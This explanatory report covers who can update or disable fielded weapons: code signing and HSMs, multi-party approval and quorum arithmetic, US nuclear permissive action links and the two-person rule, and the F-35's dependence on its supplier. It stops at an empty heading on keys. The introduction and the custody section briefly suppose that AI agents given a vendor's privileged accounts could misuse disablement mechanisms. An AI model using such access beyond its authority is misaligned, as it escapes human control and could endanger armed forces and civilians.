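# Who can disable or update a fielded weapon: keys, code signing and multi-party approval

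## How a fielded weapon is changed or disabled from a distance, and who must approve

A fielded weapon is one that armed forces already have in service. Many such weapons still depend on their makers after delivery for software fixes, updated data on maps or enemy radars, satellite links, spare parts and sometimes codes. Suppliers of these things can often change how a weapon behaves, or stop it working, from another continent. Disablement means making a weapon or its supporting service unusable, temporarily or permanently.

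Public debate about changing or disabling weapons remotely usually focuses on whether a weapon has a "kill switch", a phrase that covers mechanisms with little in common. Some require a secret number, some require an administrator's login, and one requires only that a supplier stop providing support. Depending on the mechanism, those who could misuse it may include a minister, a chief executive, a disgruntled engineer or an intruder with stolen credentials. AI agents could misuse it too if a vendor gives them access to its internal systems.

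### Five forms of control

An enabling code is one that a weapon needs before it will arm; the best-known examples are on US nuclear weapons. A disablement command stops a weapon that otherwise functions normally. A software or data update replaces part of what the device runs or reads, and can deliver an improvement, a fault or a lock by the same route. A service restriction is a limit that a provider sets on its own side, without changing the device. For example, a satellite provider can disconnect a terminal that exceeds a set speed or deny it coverage beyond a boundary. A supplier can also withhold support by no longer sending parts, data or technicians, which slowly makes the weapon less useful.

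The speeds below are rough orders of magnitude, and they vary a good deal from one system to another.

| Form of control | What the controller must possess | How fast it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Enabling code | The code, and a channel for passing it to the crew | At once: the weapon stays inert until the crew enters the code |
| Disablement command | A credential that the weapon accepts, and a working link to a receiver inside it | Seconds to minutes; no effect while the weapon is switched off or out of reach |
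| Software or data update | For signed updates, the signing key or a way to get it used; a delivery route | Hours on a connected device; weeks or months where technicians load updates by hand |
| Service restriction | A privileged account on the management network, the operator's internal system for sending commands and settings to devices | Seconds to minutes, for one device or a whole region |
| Withholding of support | Control of the parts, data or staff, through ownership, contract or export license | Weeks to years, as stocks run down and data goes stale |

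An owner's chances of resisting also depend on the method. The owner can sometimes avoid a disablement command or an unwelcome update by cutting the link or declining to install, but then misses later corrections. The owner can't block a service restriction this way, because nothing is sent to the device. Soldiers and pilots may also find it hard to tell a service restriction from jamming or an ordinary fault.

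### How code signing works

If a weapon accepted every update it received, anyone with access to the delivery route could rewrite its software. Code signing prevents this by attaching a cryptographic signature to the software, so that the device can check which key approved it and that nobody has changed it since. *Security Considerations for Code Signing* (Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2018), a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and National Security Agency (NSA), describes the usual arrangement, in which a developer writes the code, a signer manages the keys and a verifier checks the signature. For firmware, the software built into a piece of hardware, a single organization typically runs the whole arrangement, including the program on the device that checks the signature.

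When developers correct a drone's navigation software, they keep the source code in a version control system, which records who changed what. A build server turns that code into the package that the drone will run. Software then computes a hash of the package, which is a short number of fixed length (384 bits with the common function SHA-384) that changes greatly if anyone alters even one bit of the package.

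Next comes the signing request. In the workflow that Cooper and colleagues describe, one or more approvers examine the code under the organization's policy and submit it with their approval. The code signing system inspects the package, the approvals and the accompanying data, and it proceeds only if they meet its requirements. The signing key, the secret number that makes signatures, usually sits in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs on request without revealing the key. If m is the package, H the hash function and sk the signing key, the HSM returns

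s = Sign(sk, H(m)).

The company sends out m and s together, over a network or on a memory card carried by a technician. Neither the network nor the technician has to be trusted, because the drone recomputes H(m) and checks the signature against a public key, pk, which can verify signatures but not create them. It installs the package only if Verify(pk, H(m), s) succeeds. The manufacturer has already installed the trust anchor, which is the starting point for this check. In many systems, the device uses the anchor to check a certificate, and the certificate to check the signer's key, so the company can replace a stolen signing key without rebuilding every device.

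For an owner who has fallen out with a supplier, it matters a great deal whether the check on the device rejects older software and who can replace the trust anchor. Cooper and colleagues advise signing the version number along with the code where protection against rollback is wanted, so that a device refuses anything older than what it already runs. This stops an attacker from reinstalling a version with known holes, but it also stops an owner from undoing an unwelcome change by going back to the previous version. An owner who cannot replace the trust anchor cannot sign their own software for the device. Cooper and colleagues warn against permanent anchors because they would leave no remedy after a key theft. Yet according to NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024), the algorithm that checks firmware is often hard to update, and developers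 frequently lock it in for the life of a system.

The CA/Browser Forum, an industry body that sets rules for certificate issuers, governs the code-signing certificates that ordinary operating systems accept. Under its *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026), holders of these certificates must keep their signing keys in certified hardware, a stricter rule in force since June 2023. A service that signs on behalf of others must meet a higher grade of certification. The rules exclude enterprises that run their own key system for purely internal purposes, and this exclusion probably covers a weapon maker whose devices accept only its own trust anchor.

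US national security systems follow separate rules. When such a system itself signs code with LMS or XMSS, two signature schemes built from hash functions, NSA requires hardware that NIST has validated and grants no waivers. Each scheme uses a set of one-time keys, and reusing one weakens the protection, so the hardware has to track which ones have been used. NSA concedes that some outside signers may not fall under its requirements, so a contractor could sign under looser ones. Stern (2026) listed the same two schemes for software and firmware in a March presentation and anticipated no major revision.

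An HSM prevents theft of the signing key, but it cannot judge whether a request for a signature should be granted. Cooper and colleagues list honest mistakes, poor governance, insider attacks and intrusions into the build system as ways in which malicious code can acquire a valid signature. Intruders obtained valid signatures for malicious code at Adobe in 2012 and SolarWinds in 2020. The CA/Browser Forum lets a signing service authorize a signature using either multi-factor authentication or server-to-server authentication, so a build server with the right credentials can obtain a signature without any person being involved. Such a system has a human gate, meaning a step that cannot be completed without a deliberate act by a person, only if the company adds one. Cooper and colleagues suggest only that organizations "consider" having two people approve code.

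### Custody and authority

Custody is physical or technical possession of a key, code or privileged account. Authority is the legal or organizational right to order its use. A person or organization often has one without the other.

After the Cuban missile crisis, the science adviser Jerome Wiesner reported to President Kennedy on American nuclear bombs aboard allied aircraft. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a 2020 textbook chapter by the security engineer Ross Anderson, quotes the report. Visitors to runways in Germany and Turkey found aircraft ready for take-off with working nuclear weapons on board and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The US president had authority over the bombs, but for practical purposes the pilot had custody. The only visible sign of the president's authority was an 18-year-old American sentry with a carbine, who said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to leave without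 permission.

In a company, the gap between authority and custody tends to appear at lower levels. A chief executive may have the right to order a cut in service but no idea how to log in to the system that makes it, while a network engineer with a privileged account can make the cut without having the right to do so. If the company gives an AI agent the same account, the agent has custody too, whatever anyone has decided about its authority. Laws and contracts allocate authority and allow misuse to be punished afterwards, but preventing misuse as it happens depends on how custody is arranged, which is why security engineers put so much work into dividing it.

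### Two people, separate duties and quorums

Separation of duties gives different steps of a job to different people. The engineer who writes an update does not approve it, and the person who approves it does not administer the signing system. A University of Hawaii compliance table reproduces NIST's requirement to separate duties to "reduce the risk of malevolent activity without collusion". As that wording implies, two people who agree to cheat can still do so.

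The two-person rule applies to a single step or object. Nobody may be alone with the critical item or carry out the critical step alone, and each person must be able to detect a wrong act by the other. NIST's glossary similarly defines *dual authorization* as requiring at least two authorized people who can each detect an incorrect or unauthorized procedure. Approval by two people doesn't meet this definition if one of them cannot read the change.

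The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification program for contractors, published in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), adopts at its middle level a NIST catalogue that includes separation of duties. The top level adds 24 requirements, including verifying the integrity of critical software through signatures or a root of trust. The added requirements do not include 3.1.1e, which The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-172 3.1.1e* gives as dual authorization for critical or sensitive operations.

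NIST has since revised the catalogue from which the Pentagon chose those extra requirements, publishing the final version in May as *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026). The public draft, NIST's *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting CUI* (2025), called for two people to approve privileged commands but let each organization define which commands count. It bound a contractor only if an agency wrote the requirement into a contract. The Pentagon program had not yet adopted the revision when the law firm Wiley published *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026) in mid-May. These rules protect sensitive government information on contractors' computers and do not govern commands to weapons. Under these rules alone, a contractor could pass its assessment even if one engineer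 could send a disablement command without anyone else's approval.

A quorum extends the idea of a second approver by requiring k of n key-holders to approve an action before it can proceed. One way to enforce this is to divide the secret among the key-holders, a method that Blakley and Shamir invented independently in 1979. If the secret is 7, for example, it can be encoded in the line y = 7 + 3x, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. Three officers each receive one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can reconstruct the line and find the 7, but one officer alone cannot, because lines of every slope pass through a single point. Working systems do the arithmetic in a finite number system, so that a single point reveals nothing about the secret. A simpler method, and the more common one in commercial systems, keeps the key whole inside an HSM or server and uses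 software to count approvals before releasing a signature or command. Its weakness is that an administrator who can edit the list of approvers or change k to 1 can bypass the quorum.

How much a quorum helps is a matter of arithmetic. If an attacker has probability p of compromising any one holder, and the holders are independent of one another, the probability of compromising enough of them is

P = sum from i = k to n of C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i)

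where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders out of n. For a 2-of-3 quorum with p = 5%, the chance that exactly two fall is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 = 0.007125, and the chance that all three fall is 0.05³ = 0.000125. The sum is 0.725%, against 5% for a single holder.

The same formula gives the probability that a legitimate action stalls because too few holders are present. A 2-of-3 quorum stalls when at least two holders are absent. If each is absent 10% of the time, the probability is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%, compared with 10% for a single holder. On these numbers, the 2-of-3 quorum does better than a single key-holder on both measures, while a pair who must both approve does not.

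| Quorum | Attacker succeeds (each holder compromised 5% of the time) | Legitimate action blocked (each holder absent 10% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 19% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.725% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |

These figures assume that the key-holders are independent, but real ones seldom are. They may log in through the same server, answer to the same manager and believe the same forged email. If there is a 1% chance of an event that compromises all three holders at once, the attacker's chance of defeating the 2-of-3 quorum rises to 1% + 99% × 0.725%, or about 1.7%. Most of that comes from the shared weakness, so adding more holders of the same kind would barely help.

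Carelessness spreads in the same way. Anderson points out that five independent checks that each miss one error in ten should together miss only one in 100,000. In 2007, five checks failed to stop a US Air Force crew from mistakenly flying six missiles with live nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana. The storage handlers had an out-of-date schedule. The ground crew moved the missiles before the inspection was over, and the inspectors did not look through the glass portholes that would have shown them live warheads. Nobody at the control center checked the identification numbers, and the navigator did not look at the wing carrying the live missiles. The airmen had replaced the official procedure with their own informal checklist, and Anderson suggests that each person relied on the others.

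Quorums can also shrink unintentionally. In Anderson's example, a commander dies and a deputy is left with both halves of a key. In an office, a careless delegation rule can give one person both approvals while a colleague is on holiday. NIST advises rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. It also cautions that waiting for a second approval is risky when safety requires an immediate response. This concern carries some weight in war, where a unit under fire may need its service restored at once.

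### Four questions for every case

Job titles and written policies are a poor guide to how a particular weapon or service fits this scheme. Four questions get closer.

1. Who can start the action? The answer has to include everyone with custody: administrators, subcontractors, automated accounts and anyone who has stolen a password.
2. Who must agree? An approval that software enforces counts for more than one that a manual prescribes, because an insider in a hurry can skip the manual.
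3. What do the approvers see? They may have the full command and the list of devices it will reach, or only a version number and a note that the tests passed.
4. What happens if nobody acts? A weapon that needs an enabling code stays inert, while a satellite terminal keeps working until someone restricts it. An aircraft that depends on regular data files keeps flying, with information that gets older every week.

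## Nuclear weapons: enabling codes, disablement and the two-person rule

Nuclear weapons have the oldest and most developed system of divided control, and the United States has published a good deal about its own. The central device is the permissive action link (PAL). *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, defines a PAL as a device that prevents a weapon from arming or launching until someone inserts the enabling code.

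### Locks for the weapons in Europe

By 1960 the United States had stationed nuclear weapons with allied forces across Europe, some guarded by a single sentry, as Wiesner's report described. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy raised the problem, and the weapons laboratories looked for a technical solution. A prototype design from January 1961 placed a coded switch deep inside the weapon, where nobody could reach it without taking the weapon apart. The switch interrupted the arming circuits until it received the right code through a cable from a connector on the outside.

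In 1962 President Kennedy ordered technical controls for the roughly 7,000 American weapons then with NATO commands. Accounts of the motive differ. In *Nuclear Command and Control*, Anderson says Wiesner's main fear was a rogue American officer, and that the danger from foreigners was the argument the administration used to win over Congress. Elliott (2005), in *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*, gives concern about the allies as the first reason. The order of installation fits Elliott's account better, since American strategic bombers got coded controls only in the 1970s.

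Progress in Europe was slow too. In 1974, during an armed conflict between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, the US defense secretary learned that many tactical weapons still had no PAL. According to Anderson, about half the American warheads in Europe still used four-digit locks some twenty years after PAL development began.

Engineers label the successive designs by category. The public record on them is incomplete, and sources differ on some details, such as whether the first type used a four-digit or five-digit code.

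| Type | Code | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | Three to five digits | Blocked a circuit or a space inside the weapon; two people could each know half the combination |
| Category A | One code, four digits | An electromechanical switch for missile warheads; the crew plugged in a portable unit to enter the code |
| Category B | One code, four digits | Control from an aircraft cockpit; custodians could check the code, relock the weapon or change the code; later models limited the number of tries |
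| Category C | Six digits | Disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes; possibly just a late form of Category B |
| Category D | Six codes, six digits each | Different codes for different groups of weapons, with others for training or for disabling the weapon |
| Category F | Twelve digits | Similar functions with a much longer code |

Longer codes and limited tries together make it harder to guess a working code. With unlimited tries, a thief who enters one four-digit code every five seconds gets through all 10,000 in about 14 hours. A Category D switch accepts six codes out of a million. If it shut down after ten guesses, a hypothetical limit, the thief's chance of success would be about 1 in 17,000.

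In the 1960s and 1970s, American doctrine moved from massive retaliation to measured response. Each weapon then needed several codes so that a president could release one batch, such as all the nuclear artillery in Germany, and leave the rest locked. A single code for the whole arsenal was also too dangerous because a technician who opened a weapon to change its power supply might learn its code. Anderson reports that American systems now use public-key cryptography so that the holder of the universal unlock code can derive the code for one weapon, but a technician who knows that weapon's code cannot derive the universal code.

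Because a thief may also try to bypass the lock, designers added penalty mechanisms that ruin the weapon if someone tampers with it. The designers aimed to defeat even a thief with a stolen weapon, a set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory. In Elliott's survey of the 2005 stockpile, bombs for fighter aircraft had Category F locks and those for heavy bombers had Category D. He could not establish a category for the warheads on long-range missiles.

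A permissive action link (PAL) prevents unauthorized people from using a weapon. A separate switch, the stronglink, guards mainly against accidents by keeping electrical energy away from the parts that set off the weapon. Each weapon has two stronglinks, one of which lets energy through only after it receives a distinctive pattern of pulses that signals human intent. The Department of Defense does not allow the weapon to store this pattern, so a person has to enter it. Because this requirement is built into the hardware, neither a software update nor a policy change at headquarters can remove it.

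### Command disablement

A permissive action link (PAL) keeps a working weapon from arming, whereas command disablement makes the warhead inoperable. According to the Department of Defense, command disablement is started manually and non-violently disables essential components, which the Department doesn't identify. The mechanism may be inside or outside the weapon, and some weapons don't have one. According to Elliott, the PAL on the B83 bomb can also destroy vital components.

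Disablement would most obviously be used at a storage site about to fall to an enemy. The custodians on site would be the people able to trigger it, although the public descriptions name no rank or unit. One unconfirmed report mentions a remote option on some permissive action links (PALs), but the official description specifies manual activation. Nobody can disarm or recall a missile once it has left its silo or submarine.

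The Department gives no reason for keeping disablement local, but two are likely. A warhead's critical parts sit behind a barrier that blocks electrical energy from outside, and a radio receiver would need another way through it. An adversary could also use a remote command to neutralize the arsenal without firing a shot. Suppliers of conventional weapons and satellite services accept the risk of an adversary using the command whenever they build one into a network.

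Active protection is a third mechanism, which detects tampering and automatically damages critical components. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) lists it separately from both PALs and command disablement. The designers let this mechanism ruin a weapon without human action, but they kept a person in the arming sequence.

### Who has custody of the codes

The president carries a plastic card with a code that proves the president's identity to a command center, but does not carry the codes that unlock the weapons. *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle's 2025 report for the Federation of American Scientists, explains that a machine at the National Security Agency reportedly generates the card's random code each day. The codes that enable a launch follow a separate route, which is easiest to trace for the Minuteman III, the American land-based missile. The following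 table draws on that report and on the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023).

| Step | Who has custody | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing code data for a squadron | US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces | Its computer calculates check numbers for the data |
| Making code materials | The codes staff of the missile wing | The wing's own computer must first verify those check numbers |
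| Delivery and installation | Courier and installation teams | No person or team may have enough material to reveal what a launch requires |
| Storage in the missile | The silo, under lock and alarm | The warhead goes on only after the missile's verification number matches the wing's |
| Release of unlock codes | A national command center | Officers send them only with an authenticated order |
| Launch | Crews in underground launch centers | They have keys and authenticators but get the unlock codes with the order |

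A person who has seen the number that a missile's computer should produce may not enter that missile's silo until the computer has produced the number and someone has verified that it matches. Otherwise the same person could alter the missile's memory and supply the expected answer. People who have had access to current code values need an escort to enter a launch center or silo.

The launch sequence takes minutes. The president chooses a strike option and reads out the code on the card. The command center, normally the Pentagon's, turns the order into an encrypted message, reportedly about 150 characters long, that contains the strike plan, launch time, authentication codes and unlock codes. Each crew takes a sealed card from a locked safe and compares the codes on it with those in the message. If they match, the crew enters the plan, unlocks the missiles and turns its keys at the set time.

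Under a procedure the Department of Defense set out in 1996, US custodians hand over nuclear bombs for allied aircraft in Europe only after valid orders arrive through two channels. NATO commanders tell the allied unit that it has a mission, and American commanders tell the US custodial unit that it may release the weapon. Current Air Force rules let commanders deviate from many safety requirements in an emergency, but they may not give up American custody without a valid order.

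### The two-person rule in practice

In its instruction on nuclear surety, the U.S. Air Force (2020) calls its version of the rule the two-person concept and applies it to weapons, their systems and critical components. A commander must authorize every member of a team. Each member must be trained in surety, assigned to the task and certified under a personnel reliability program, which screens for medical and behavioral problems. Each must also know the surety requirements of the work and be able to spot a wrong act promptly.

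A lone person in a restricted zone violates the two-person rule if they had a chance to tamper, even if they touched nothing. An emergency that threatens lives or the security of a weapon can excuse a breach, but a war exercise can't. Two people with only interim certification may not form a team. The U.S. Air Force also bars people with a clearance called Sigma 14, which covers ways of defeating the controls on a nuclear weapon, from any team with access to one. In a software company, by contrast, the people who know best how to bypass the controls would often be the administrators.

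The Air Force applies the two-person rule strictly during maintenance at a launch center. In one permitted arrangement, a single guard watches a door with two combination locks, and nobody may know both combinations. The maintenance team also puts a numbered seal on the door and reads the number to someone at another site, both when closing the door and when breaking the seal. The team may not store spare seals on site, so an intruder could not secretly replace a broken one.

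Two officers, who turn separate keys, staff each launch center. According to *Two-man rule*, an entry in The President and the Bomb's online archive, the keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in the time allowed. One officer may sleep on duty, but both must be awake if, for example, the authenticator safe is open, someone has inserted code values, or the blast door is unsecured.

Launching also requires agreement between launch centers. A squadron has 50 missiles and five launch crews, each of which casts a vote by turning its keys. Two votes are enough to launch the missiles, even if the other three crews refuse to take part. Requiring two votes rather than all five makes it more likely that the squadron can still launch after an attack. If each center had an even chance of surviving, at least two would survive 81% of the time, while all five would survive only 3% of the time.

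A single launch vote starts a timer, which the U.S. Air Force sets to at least 30 minutes so that crews elsewhere can notice the command and cancel it with an inhibit command. They must begin doing so immediately if they see signs of an unauthorized launch command. If no crew cancels the vote, it takes effect when the time runs out, which lets a sole surviving crew carry out an order. Because this safeguard depends on another crew being able to see the command and respond, safety rules normally require at least two launch centers to be able to monitor and inhibit every silo. When only one center in a squadron can do so, in peacetime that center must get rid of its launch codes and keep only the inhibit code.

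### One person may order it

A launch requires several people to act at every level below the president, but the president alone can order one. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, traces the practice of sole authority to August 10, 1945, when President Truman barred further atomic bombings without his express approval. The National Security Council made it written policy in 1948. The president need not consult anyone, and a determined president can bypass the defense secretary, whose role is advisory.

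Some people in the chain of command could still resist a launch order. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officers receiving an unexplained order would ask questions, call in advisers and refuse if the order was illegal. Launch crews can hardly do the same, because they sit underground without knowing why the order came. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried about President Nixon's state of mind, told officers to check any launch order with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. General Mark Milley gave officers similar advice near the end of President Trump's first term, though neither he nor Schlesinger had the legal power to block an order.

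Defenders of sole authority argue that requiring a second approver would slow the decision and weaken deterrence. A president warned of incoming missiles might have less than ten minutes to decide. The second approver could be dead, unreachable or opposed to the launch, and an enemy might plan on that. Knight-Boyle adds that giving an unelected official a veto would probably be unconstitutional, and that a defense secretary appointed by the president would be a weak check.

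The argument from speed is much weaker when the United States is considering a first strike, because no incoming missile limits the time to decide. Bills introduced in 2025 focus on first strikes. One, from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, would require congressional approval. Another, from Representative Scott Peters, would require the defense secretary to certify to Congress that the order was valid and legal. Knight-Boyle objects that officials would then have to decide, in a crisis, whether the country was already under attack. If any one of several officials could give the second approval, a single death would be less likely to block a response, but the constitutional objection would remain. Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best available arrangement as long as the weapons exist.

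The locks therefore protect against a launch that the president has not ordered, but not against a reckless presidential order, because the order includes the codes.

### Readiness against control

The armed forces resisted PALs for years because a lock can keep a weapon from working when its owner needs it. Elliott describes two versions of this problem. The first is that launch procedures take time, and damage to a launch center might put the codes out of reach. The second is how far down the chain of command to distribute the codes. If one headquarters holds them all, an enemy can disable the arsenal by destroying that headquarters or cutting its communications, but giving them to many units makes theft and misuse easier.

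The argument that locks made the weapons more usable in a crisis eventually persuaded the military. Commanders could scatter locked weapons across many sites, making them harder for an enemy to destroy, without giving up control. The locks also add little delay to missile launches, because the unlock codes arrive in the same message as the launch order. A Minuteman can leave its silo as little as two minutes after its crew receives that message.

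The loss of headquarters is harder to guard against. Aircraft can take over from the fixed command centers and transmit the launch order. Anderson also describes backup schemes, built on the same mathematics as secret sharing, in which combinations of officials or commanders could arm a weapon together. Earlier, presidents used the cruder method of delegating authority in advance. From 1956 Eisenhower allowed certain commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him. Standing orders in force from 1957 to 1968 called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. President Johnson narrowed them, and the last known delegation of this kind ended in 1992.

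A dispute about the Minuteman missile also stems from the conflict between readiness and control. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, said that Strategic Air Command, which then ran the missiles, had set their codes to 00000000 and misled a succession of presidents and defense secretaries about it. In Elliott's account, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had the locks installed, and the command chose zeros so that the locks would not slow a launch. The locks became active only in 1977. The Air Force has denied ever using a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman.

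The two sides may have been talking about different devices. According to Anderson, one reply to Blair was that the zeros applied only to a use-control code, and Elliott observes that eight digits match none of the known PAL categories. Outsiders can't settle the matter without the technical records. Blair's charge is plausible, since the command had a motive and the custody needed to act on it. Even if he was right, one person could not have launched a missile, because the keys and the votes were still in place. But the missiles would have lacked protection against a group of officers acting together without an order.

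### Britain's submarines

American ballistic-missile submarines went without a coded lock for much longer. Crews at sea were hard to reach by radio and unlikely to lose their weapons to a foreign army, so the Navy relied on procedure. A launch reportedly takes four people, including the captain and the missile officer. In 1997 the Pentagon finished fitting the submarines with a device that makes crews wait for a code from outside the vessel.

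Britain, by contrast, chose not to make its Trident submarines, which carry its nuclear deterrent, depend on codes sent from outside. Its government feared that an attack could kill everyone entitled to send the codes and leave a submarine commander unable to fire. As Anderson described the arrangement in 2020, the material needed to arm the missiles is kept on board in safes controlled by the boat's officers, along with a letter from the prime minister on when they should use the weapons. The officers can fire if they agree among themselves to do so.

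The British prime minister has authority over the submarine's missiles, but its officers have everything they need to launch them. They could still launch after a strike on London, but no lock would prevent an unauthorized launch if enough of them conspired or made the same mistake. Officers on the Soviet submarine B-59 came close to such a mistake on October 27, 1962, when American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force it to the surface. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, believed that war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. The rules on board required three senior officers to agree, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused.

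## The F-35: no known off-switch, but one supplier of updates and mission data

An air force that buys the F-35, Lockheed Martin's stealth fighter, has custody of the jets and flies them with its own pilots, but it relies on the United States for software, threat data and spare parts. This makes it less self-sufficient than the crew of a British missile submarine. Nineteen governments have agreed to buy the F-35, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the Pentagon's F-35 Joint Program Office (JPO), which has more than 2,200 people, manages the program for all of them.

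### The fear of March 2025 and the denials

After President Trump paused military aid to Ukraine and cut off intelligence assistance in March 2025, newspapers across Europe began to ask whether Washington could also switch off its allies' F-35s. The rumor was old, but now Joachim Schranzhofer, head of communications at Hensoldt, a German company that works with Lockheed, called the kill switch "more than just a rumor." The Dutch member of parliament Nordkamp asked the government what it made of the remark (*Vragen van het lid Nordkamp (GroenLinks-PvdA) aan de Minister van Defensie*, 2025).

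On March 18 the JPO stated, "There is no kill switch," and added that existing agreements ensure that all operators can sustain and operate their aircraft, as Breaking Defense's *No, there’s no ‘kill switch’* (2025) reported. Unlike the denial that a device exists, the assurance about agreements is a promise about American conduct, which a later decision in Washington could break. A week earlier, the defense news site TWZ had asked the JPO how the United States would disconnect a country. In its reply, published in TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, the JPO praised the partnership but described no procedure.

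Lockheed Martin pointed to statements by Belgian and Swiss officials instead of issuing its own refutation, according to *There Is No Kill Switch*, a news article on the company's website. The Belgian statement was cautious. General Frederik Vansina, the chief of defense, said Belgium had "no indication" that a remote shutdown was possible.

The Swiss defense ministry issued the strongest denial. In the statement, which Lockheed Martin republished as *Switzerland Can Use the F-35A Independently*, the ministry said that nobody could remotely control or block the jet by interfering with its electronics from outside, and that Switzerland needs nobody's consent to use its weapons in its own defense. But Switzerland was still waiting for its jets, so the ministry was presumably relying on its contract and on American assurances. It conceded that Switzerland would have to develop the whole system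 at home to be completely independent. In the Netherlands, according to the technology magazine Computable, State Secretary for Defense Gijs Tuinman told parliament that the United States had no software control over how the Dutch use the F-35 and that he knew of no software locks or geographic limits.

TWZ found no evidence of a kill switch either. Foreign owners would find it hard to rule out a hidden function, because they did not write the roughly eight million lines of code the jet runs. Still, no known document, defector or incident points to one.

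The denials are much less reassuring about withheld support. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Breaking Defense that the United States cannot take control of an F-35 remotely, but that the jets "would quickly be hobbled" without American maintenance, parts and computer networks. Portugal's defense minister had this dependence in mind when he warned that the United States might limit "use, maintenance, components." Canada, which had ordered 88 jets, opened a review of the purchase in the same month. The dispute was continuing in late November 2026, when the Pentagon rebuked Canada over the review, according to ABC News' *Pentagon sharply rebukes Canada over defense spending* (2026).

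### What the jet needs from its supplier

Five kinds of support matter most. Official documents put almost no times on their loss, so the last column is a rough estimate.

| Support | Who produces it | Who approves or loads it | When its loss would matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics system (ALIS, now giving way to ODIN) | Lockheed and the JPO | The program runs the central network; ground crews use it at their bases | Weeks to months, as maintenance and ordering get harder |
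| Mission data files | Laboratories in Florida, some with partner staff | The US Air Force tests and releases them; crews load them before flight | Days to weeks in a war; months or more in peacetime |
| Cryptographic keys | Largely the US government | The customer's own staff normally load them | When the current keys expire |
| Flight software | Lockheed | The JPO releases it after testing; maintainers install it | Months to years, unless a serious fault needs fixing |
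| Spare parts and repairs | Lockheed, the engine maker Pratt & Whitney and their suppliers | The program allocates parts from a shared pool; maintainers fit them | Weeks for scarce parts; months for the fleet |

### ALIS and ODIN

The Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) records each jet's maintenance, orders parts and supports mission planning. Software updates and mission data also pass through it. The F-35 program is gradually replacing ALIS with the cloud-based Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN).

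Commentators disagree about what would happen to a jet cut off from both. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Denies the F-35 Has a Kill Switch* says that losing access can make the aircraft impossible to fly. The Aviationist's *The F-35 ‘Kill Switch’* (2025) says that neither system connects to the jet's operational controls, so the aircraft would remain flyable but maintenance would become far more complex. The second account fits better with what the systems do, but maintainers who cannot look up a part's history or order a replacement will eventually have to ground the jet.

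Some customers have limited the data they share through the network. In 2019 an Italian wing commander said that Italy would soon receive tools for choosing which logistics data left the country, and Switzerland says that it decides what it shares. These filters help protect secrets, but they can't ensure that the United States keeps sending updates or data.

TWZ has also warned that an attacker could use the network to feed in false information or disrupt operations. The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), is supposed to find such weaknesses early but has had trouble doing so. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, the program held only three of nine planned cyber tests in fiscal year 2025, mainly because the test team had lost staff, though the JPO's funding priorities also limited testing. Those three tests revealed new deficiencies. Testers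 could not risk disruptive attacks because they had worked only on permanently grounded aircraft that the program also needed for software development.

### Mission data files and the partner laboratories

A mission data file is the F-35's library of threats and targets. The jet uses it to identify the radars and other emitters that its sensors pick up, and to plot a route that minimizes its chance of detection. The aviation journalist Bill Sweetman says the file needs rapid and frequent updates in a conflict, and he considers this dependency more serious than any supposed kill switch.

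In 2016 the foreign partners had "no indigenous capability" to create this data, an official told Air Force Reserve Command. The US Air Force set up the Partner Support Complex that year at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida to do the work with them. 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *F-35 Partner Support Complex* lists three laboratories:

| Laboratory | Customers | Partner staff | US staff |
|---|---|---|---|
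| ACURL | Australia, Canada, United Kingdom | 40 British, 20 Australian | 30 |
| NIRL | Norway, Italy | 8 Italian, 7 Norwegian | 35 |
| XRL | All other foreign customers | None listed | 40 |

The foreign customers pay the full cost, but American policy bars them from running independent tests outside the continental United States, and security rules reserve certain functions for US citizens. In May 2026 a new unit, the 337th Electronic Warfare Squadron, took over the complex's work (Brown, 2026, *350 SWW activates 337 EWS, Inactivates F-35 PSC*).

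Specialists from partner countries work in these laboratories, and Italy produced its first file in 2022. Britain and Australia staff a joint unit at Eglin, 80 Squadron, which Canada was due to join in 2024, according to Lockheed Martin's *Allies Strengthen F-35 Mission Data Partnership*. But they work on American soil under American rules, so the United States could shut them out. Britain saw this risk early and asked for its own laboratory. By Sweetman's account, the United States gave its final refusal in 2009, reasoning that partners would trust it to act in good faith.

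A country that lost access to new mission data would presumably keep the last file it had loaded. That file would still work for routine patrols but would become less useful as an enemy moved its air defenses or changed their signals. Pettyjohn expects that jets without updates could fly but would be much more likely to be shot down.

### Keys for communications and navigation

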